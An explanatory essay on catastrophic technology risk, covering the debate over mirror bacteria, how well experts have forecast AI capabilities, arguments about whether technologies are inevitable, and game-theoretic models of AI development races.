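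They did not think medicine or laboratory safeguards would solve the problem. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could treat every field and forest with them. Scientists could design the bacteria to depend on a substance found only in laboratories, but this safeguard might fail because of evolution or human error, and another group could make a version without it.

The 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows they are safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They did not ask for new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and which chemists can make without mirror bacteria. This precaution is unusual in that it leaves most of the expected benefits available, and few of the precautions proposed for AI would do the same.

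### The objections

Critics dispute both the danger and the timing. According to Ornes, some note that glycans, a type of carbohydrate, already exist in left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both forms. If it can also recognise enough of a mirror bacterium, the argument that infection would go unchecked is much weaker. The immunologist Timothy Hand, one of the 38, initially had a similar doubt because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier stages of the immune response, in which cells must detect the invader before antibody production can start.

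A mirror bacterium might also be bad at causing disease. The Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British science advisers raised this possibility, because reversed molecules may interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues would reply that a bacterium does not need these mechanisms if nothing stops it from growing. The risk therefore depends largely on how badly the immune system would fail. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism, though experiments with mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty.

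Other critics think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research that could lead to new medicines. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, although he wants the discussion to continue.

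The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), an account of a September 2025 workshop, records similar disagreement. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. These were the views of individuals, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

Zhu's complaint about timing counts against banning useful research now, but much less against banning the creation of mirror organisms, because nobody can create them yet and a ban would give up almost nothing. The practical dispute is about where to stop on the way to a mirror organism, and it centres on the mirror ribosome. Ornes reports that Adamala sees a natural line there, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between the two, and wants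 to develop mirror ribosomes because they could produce medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemical methods can. If Adamala is right, a rule that forbids only the finished organism would apply only very late in the process.

### What institutions did in 2025 and 2026

UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*. It repeats the estimate that mirror cells are at least a decade away and proposes a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

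Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, went further in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. If they are right, there could be almost no warning time, so work on any safeguard that takes years to agree has to start early. They recommend that the United States begin work now on laws and treaties, seek cooperation with China, and promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so.

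The claim that there will be few warning signs is debatable. Each unfinished step in the table would be a visible advance if researchers published it, and a mirror ribosome would be an especially clear warning. But it would give little warning if the work were secret, or if the remaining steps turned out to be as easy as Adamala expects.

These measures are mostly recommendations and voluntary funding decisions. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may pursue it despite the risks. Restraint is easy while nobody can build one, so the last two years are weak evidence of how well restraint would hold once scientists were close to succeeding.

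### Could an engineered disease kill everyone?

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) challenges Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic. He starts from a passage in which Ord argues that as biotechnology becomes available to thousands or millions of times more people, those people are more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone.

Giving more people access to the technology increases the risk only if those who want to cause harm can succeed. Suppose a million people gain access and one in a million wants to destroy humanity. The group then contains, on average, one such person, and the risk depends on what that person can do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than nine in ten beginners failed to complete the core tasks with a harmless virus, even though they had access to information, a free laboratory and eight weeks to try.

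Killing everyone is also far harder than killing a great many people. A disease that killed 99.9% of people today would leave about eight million alive, many probably in remote places or strict isolation. Ord's estimate also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, but anyone defending it on those grounds has to explain why millions of survivors would never recover.

Mirror bacteria are the best answer to this objection. An ordinary epidemic can run out of people to infect, and people can escape it by avoiding one another. Mirror bacteria that lived in soil and water and killed crops and animals would also threaten isolated survivors. This makes extinction easier to imagine, but nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and predictions about how they would behave are disputed.

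Thorstad has a separate argument about how much it is worth to prevent extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he argues that people overestimate this value when they ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers that humanity would still face. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity can expect to survive for about one year divided by that risk:

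Expected survival in years ≈ 1 ÷ annual risk

Ord's estimate of total existential risk, one in six per century, is about 0.18% a year. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect to last only about 550 more years. Preventing a deadly pandemic today would then save those 550 years, rather than the millions or billions people often have in mind. So someone who believes existential risk is very high and will stay high has less reason to think that preventing any one disaster secures a vast future.

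*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the annual risk may be much lower than Thorstad's argument requires. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. The risk may also fall as people learn to protect themselves. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's argument is also weaker against precautions that would prevent ordinary pandemics as well, since much of their value comes from saving lives now.

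## How well can experts predict when a missing capability will arrive?

The case for waiting assumes that people can predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. Experts have tried to predict when advanced AI will arrive for more than half a century, and enough of their short-term forecasts have now reached their target dates to be checked. In recent years, AI has mostly passed difficult tests sooner than they predicted. Experts have also expected several technologies that have to work in the physical world to advance faster than they did.

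### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys. It asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts collected the next answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

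| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061. That date moved one year earlier over the next six years, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier. Researchers who keep moving their dates earlier have probably reacted too little to past progress, although a single large jump is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

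Forecast dates in other surveys have not moved steadily in one direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected even odds by 2040 to 2050, so the newest date, 2042, is back within that range. When another team questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that the sample was so small that the change could be chance. Since none of these dates has arrived, the revisions show only that researchers' opinions have changed, and it is too early to say that the long-range forecasts were wrong.

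### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of narrower abilities are easier to check. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers' answers from 2016 implied nine milestones would be reached by March 2023, and that ten had been. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the researchers did only a little better than that. Moving all their forecasts sooner or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse, so they had no strong bias in either direction.

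Later forecasters did much worse on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI tests, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One unexpected advance in language models would raise all four scores, so the four mistakes are not independent.

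The same thing happened in late 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. A score of 14% is about two problems, so a difference of three problems made the experts' date years too late.

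People who expected fast progress did better on some of these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected AI to match humans by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is some reason to take their longer-term forecasts seriously, but in FRI's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk.

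### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how wrong experts can be about a dangerous capability. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

The median expert said 0.3%. FRI then asked for the same estimate assuming that AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that go wrong. The median rose to 1.5%. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

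Most of the panel thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. AI had probably also acquired a second capability from the study, answering long questions about creating biological threats. A government that scheduled its safeguards around the panel's dates would have expected at least five years to prepare, but would have had almost none.

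The panel thought safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how well beginners with AI would do in a laboratory. Before the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues came out, FRI asked 77 people how many beginners with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks. The median answer was 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters came closest with 16%. Virologists were furthest off with 40%, even though they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the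 tasks are for beginners.

The same 77 people put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. They answered after o3 had matched the virologists, and the earlier panel had said the risk would be 1.5% if that happened. The comparison is rough because the panels and the exact questions differed, and the later group may have been counting on safeguards. But it suggests that experts overestimate how much a test result will change their minds. After learning the trial's results, most of those who answered again kept their risk estimate the same or lowered it slightly.

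### Forecasts that were too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But most people polled at a London lecture series in 1972 thought human-level AI would take at least fifty years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Molecular nanotechnology is a more awkward case, because people who study existential risk took it as seriously as AI. In 2002, Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. At a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to help end poverty and disease in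 the 2020s. The decade has three years left, and nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler or appears close to building one.

Self-replicating machines may still arrive, since nobody has shown them to be impossible. But anyone who had spent heavily on defences against them in 2002 would have gained little so far. Experts in FRI's tournament made milder versions of the same mistake. For example, they expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

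Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions, have moved both earlier and later. One question asks when a "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a reading test, and also learn an old video game. During much of 2023 and 2024 the median date was 2026 or 2027, but by July 2026 it had slipped to August 2028. An earlier shift towards nearer dates was much larger, from about fifty years away to about five, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. Metaculus forecasters have done better than naive guesses on AI questions, according to *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*.

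### How the question changes the answer

In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents predict that automating every occupation will become feasible decades later than automating every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they may have ignored the instruction to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt.

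Even when the capability is defined the same way, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year in which the chance will reach 50%, and the other half for the chance of success within a fixed number of years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied that AI would outperform people at every task in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. AI Impacts gives the two equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. It also has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

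Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the conference group typically gave earlier dates, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The AI Impacts surveys may lean toward later dates. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that the respondents probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Researchers at those companies see the newest models first, but their employers benefit when people believe that AGI is close.

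### Will there be an alarm?

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no unmistakable sign that advanced AI is close. If he is right, predicted dates matter more. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Among people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

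A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI would be more like the smoke, because each person could find an innocent explanation for it while seeing other people stay calm.

Experts may not give advance warning of a new technology, because it can look distant even to the people about to invent it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. This example shows that such mistakes happen, but it is little evidence of how common they are. Simon and Kurzweil made the opposite mistake, predicting advances sooner than they came.

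Public reactions since then support part of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, many people signed two public letters about AI safety, and governments began to consider regulation. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users despite excellent test scores. Lovely quotes two of President Trump's AI advisers in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene version of an MIT Technology Review article. David Sacks said the predictions of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

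Within a year the mood had changed again. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, dates the change to the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive told his staff he was open to one.

So people react before a catastrophe more than Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room analogy suggests, but they still have no agreed signal. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A small online poll is poor evidence of the exact proportions, but it shows that researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Officials also relaxed in 2025 because of one disappointing product, even though AI was still passing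 tests sooner than forecasters expected.

### How wide is an honest range?

Three recent forecasts of when AI will be able to match or outperform people have middle dates that span sixteen years. *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from Astral Codex Ten, gives the earliest, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the latest.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
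|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | – | 2042 | – |
| FRI's experts, 2026 | Beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

FRI's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Dropping that assumption makes the dates later. The chance of AGI by 2050 becomes roughly 80% × 50% = 40%, and the chance by 2039 about 20%. The range of plausible dates therefore has to include the next few years as well as the second half of the century.

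Differing definitions explain some of this spread, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues attribute about half the variation in FRI's forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. Consulting a single expert therefore gives too narrow a range.

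The forecast dates have moved earlier, but the range between them hasn't clearly narrowed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, the year with a 10% chance of arrival moved from 2029 to 2027, and the year with a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, so the gap shrank from 31 years to 20. But the range widened slightly relative to the time left, because the 50% date was about five times as far away as the 10% date in 2022 and six times as far away in 2023.

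Ord advises people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. For example, a safeguard that takes eight years to build would be ready in 2034 if work began now. Of the forecasts above, Astral Codex Ten's gives an even chance that AGI arrives by then, while the FRI panel's gives less than a one in five chance.

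## Are the missing technologies inevitable?

Forecasters disagree about when the missing capabilities will arrive. Some people think the timing hardly matters, because the capabilities will come eventually whatever anyone does. If they are right, it is a waste to wait for proof or to try to stop a technology. There are several arguments that the capabilities are inevitable, and some establish much less than others.

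### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will be obtained, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. This "technological completion conjecture" does not cover every possible technology.

He reasons that neglect only postpones a capability. If nobody funds the direct route to it, people may get there indirectly, or general advances may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Mirror bacteria could arrive this way even if every funder refused to pay for them. Biologists would still be learning to build ordinary bacteria from non-living parts, and chemists would still be making mirror molecules for use as drugs. Each advance would leave less work for anyone who wanted to make mirror bacteria.

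Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never manage it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. He accepts that a reader might find the idea plausible without believing it is strictly true. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it more broadly, to cover every capability the laws of physics allow. That version is harder to believe because it includes capabilities nobody wants.

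The conjecture applies as long as research as a whole does not cease. A ban on one technology would not end all research, so if the conjecture is true, such a ban can only delay the capability. Human extinction would end all research. The conjecture therefore does not imply that humanity will obtain every dangerous capability, since the first one might cause extinction before the rest are developed.

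The conjecture also gives no date by which a technology will arrive. Suppose a capability has a 1% chance of arriving each year. Its chance of arriving is over 99% within 500 years, but only about 40% within fifty. If restrictions halve the annual chance, the capability will still almost certainly arrive eventually, but its chance of arriving within fifty years falls to about 22%. Any estimate of risk over a stated period depends on the chance of arrival within that period, which people can change even if the conjecture is true.

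### Simultaneous invention

Some historical evidence for inevitability comes from discoveries that several people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others, who gave up when they saw that somebody had published first.

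This pattern is likely when many people are trying. If five teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. Removing one team lowers it only to 94%.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that breakthroughs tend to come within a certain window of time, and gave neural networks as an example. Researchers had the basic ideas for training them long before computers were cheap enough to make those ideas useful. Once computing was cheap, he said, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have found the ideas if nobody had known them already.

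A list of inventions that people made twice leaves out possible inventions that nobody made, so it cannot show how common those are. The calculation above also assumes that the five teams succeed or fail independently, but a law or a shortage of materials could stop them all at once. In Dafoe's example, the price of computing held everyone back until roughly the same time. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one scientist who abstains will change little, but much weaker evidence that a rule binding everyone would also change little.

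### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of technological momentum, the tendency of a technology to become harder to redirect as money, institutions and skills gather around it. Dafoe's example is American cities. Once people had built them around the car, dense, walkable centres became hard to add. But he also thinks people exaggerate such effects. Often one technology beat another because it was cheaper or worked better, and early investment in the loser would have changed little.

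Momentum explains why people keep using and extending what they already have, so it is a poor reason to expect them to build something nobody has started. Mirror bacteria have no factories or customers, unlike AI, which has a large industry behind it.

Momentum is also a reason to act early. If a technology gets harder to redirect every year, it is easiest to redirect at the start. Dafoe similarly advises people about to invest heavily in new infrastructure to ask whether it will make a different path harder to choose later.

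### Competition between those who adopt and those who abstain

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner described technology as developing almost independently of what people wanted. A later generation of historians and sociologists, the constructivists, studied in detail how people had developed technologies such as the bicycle. They found competing visions and many dead ends, and they rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society.

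Dafoe thinks the two groups were looking at different scales. He imagines scientists who study waves, see only wind and falling stones as causes, and so dismiss a colleague's claim that the Moon affects sea level. The colleague is right about the tides but has not explained how the Moon causes them. Determinists, in his view, had likewise noticed real patterns over centuries but lacked a mechanism to explain them.

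Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but then it has to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the rival. Japan largely gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steam warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe also cites Hughes's account of British electricity, in which local power stations suited the country's ideas about democracy and lasted until the pressures of war made them too expensive.

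Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, support part of this. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger. But countries mostly adopt technology that somebody abroad has already invented, so the argument has less bearing on whether a technology gets invented at all. It also implies that states would adopt new technology more slowly if competition between them were weaker.

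*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, challenges the assumption that all societies end up on the same path. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant society without a writing system. People often dismiss such cases by saying the societies were not "real" technological civilisations. The essay argues that it is circular to claim that all civilisations converge on certain technologies if having them is part of the definition of a civilisation. Such cases show that societies can follow different paths for centuries, but not that the world as a whole has failed to obtain an important capability, since writing developed elsewhere.

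Dafoe's mechanism also applies much better to some dangers than to others, because competition rewards technologies that help the people who use them. AI that writes software or breaks into computer networks is valuable long before it could threaten humanity, so developers benefit from each step towards the dangerous level. Mirror bacteria might kill the people and crops of the country that made them, so there is little reason to want them, except perhaps as a threat. An AI that nobody can control would not help its owner either, but a company in a close race may learn that it can't control its AI only after building it.

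### How a race affects safety

Competition can also change how carefully people build a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
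3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. However, the team has also made a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the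 gain and the loss are equal:

*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, and therefore *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and *e* and *μ* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

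| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information about their capabilities all make the race more dangerous. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. However, extra teams lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take chances, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

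The percentages come from simple assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also cannot show that powerful AI is inevitable, because it assumes that somebody builds it and that no team can opt out.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, so the same choice affects both how soon AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms and riskier when there are many.

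They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise brings the winner 100 and the losers nothing. The winner's expected payoff is −20 and each loser's is −80. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would prefer to be the winner.

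A race is therefore poor evidence that the racers think the prize is worth the danger. In the model, the outcome also depends on rules people can change. If one firm could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and in some cases all of them would gain. Bueno de Mesquita says this may be why some firms ask for regulation that would also bind them.

### Is the claim self-serving or self-fulfilling?

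Some of the people who call AI unstoppable are spending heavily to build it. Critics of inevitability argue that this spending would be unnecessary if AI were coming anyway. The spending is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is compatible with believing that AI is inevitable, because a company may expect somebody to build AGI and still pay a great deal to be first.

Another complaint is that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives and gives developers an excuse for their choices. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste effort where competition works against them. He now works for a company that is trying to build AGI, though he developed his theory earlier, as an academic. According to *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a summary of the interview, he is less fatalistic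 than that title suggests and thinks people have some ability to steer how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two countries can each race to develop it or hold back. Each country gives a value of 4 to both holding back, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while the other races. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, the expected value of holding back is 4*q* and that of racing is 2 + *q*, so it should hold back if *q* is more than two-thirds. Two countries that trust each other to hold back will therefore both do so, while two with the same preferences that think a race is inevitable will both race.

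Whether real countries have such preferences is disputed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so trust alone would not help. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argues that racing is in nobody's interest because it would make nuclear conflict and other catastrophes more likely, would leave less chance for safety research to work, and might not give the winner decisive power over the losers. If the main reason to race is fear that a rival will dominate, that fear is an equally good reason to seek an agreement. This argument works only if each side can trust or check the other, which is hard when the work is mostly software.

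### What "eventually" leaves open

Even if a capability is certain to arrive, people can influence when it arrives, who gets it first and which safeguards exist by then. Discussing his own conjecture, Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and culture around them, and that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

Differential technology development is the policy of trying to change the order by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in 2022. Dafoe describes three kinds of protective technology. Some make the dangerous thing safer, as seat belts do for cars, and in principle somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car. Some defend society against it, as a vaccine does against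 a disease. Others replace it, as solar power might have replaced fossil fuels if it had become cheap earlier.

If a dangerous capability arrives in ten years and the defence in twelve, the world will be exposed for two years. Bringing the defence forward by two years or delaying the danger by two would close the gap, without anyone having to stop the technology for good.

Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that it is easy to apply. Applying it means finding two technologies that are both within reach, predicting where each will lead, and persuading people to work on the one they would otherwise have neglected. Knowing which technology will soon work is valuable enough to build a business on, so opportunities that nobody has noticed should be rare. Research can also have unintended uses, as when cheaper ways to make vaccines help someone make pathogens. These doubts are most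 serious for plans to choose between whole technological futures. A safeguard against a specific danger, such as better screening of DNA orders, is less affected because its designers don't have to predict all its consequences.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Better timing may not be enough if a technology makes mass destruction easy for almost anyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that people had discovered an easy way to make nuclear bombs. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, which would be catastrophic but not in itself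 existential.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. If each ball had a one in a thousand chance of being black, a thousand draws would have about a 63% chance of including at least one black ball. Nobody knows the real proportion, and humanity's survival so far shows only that black balls are not very common among the easy discoveries.

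One remedy Bostrom discusses is a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them. The main criticism of his argument is that a government with that much power could become a permanent tyranny, which could be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. Bostrom recognises the danger, but a world government that could prevent every misuse of technology would also be very hard to remove.

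Other critics object to the urn metaphor because one invention can make another less dangerous. A cheap vaccine, for example, can limit the harm an engineered virus does. Some conclude that faster progress is safer, since doubling the speed of all research would cut a two-year wait for a defence to one year. But faster research does not by itself speed up the writing of laws and treaties, and a shorter wait helps little if the harm comes at once.

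### What follows for action

If a technology is certain to arrive, trying to prevent it forever is futile, but preparing for it is more valuable than if it might never arrive. In the first section's example, a precaution that halved the danger from technology X reduced risk by 1.5 percentage points when X was 60% likely to arrive, and would reduce it by 2.5 points if X were certain to arrive.

If a technology might never arrive, preparing for it is worth somewhat less, but trying to prevent its arrival could reduce the risk. In the same example, lowering the chance of arrival from 60% to 30% would reduce the risk exactly as much as the precaution does.

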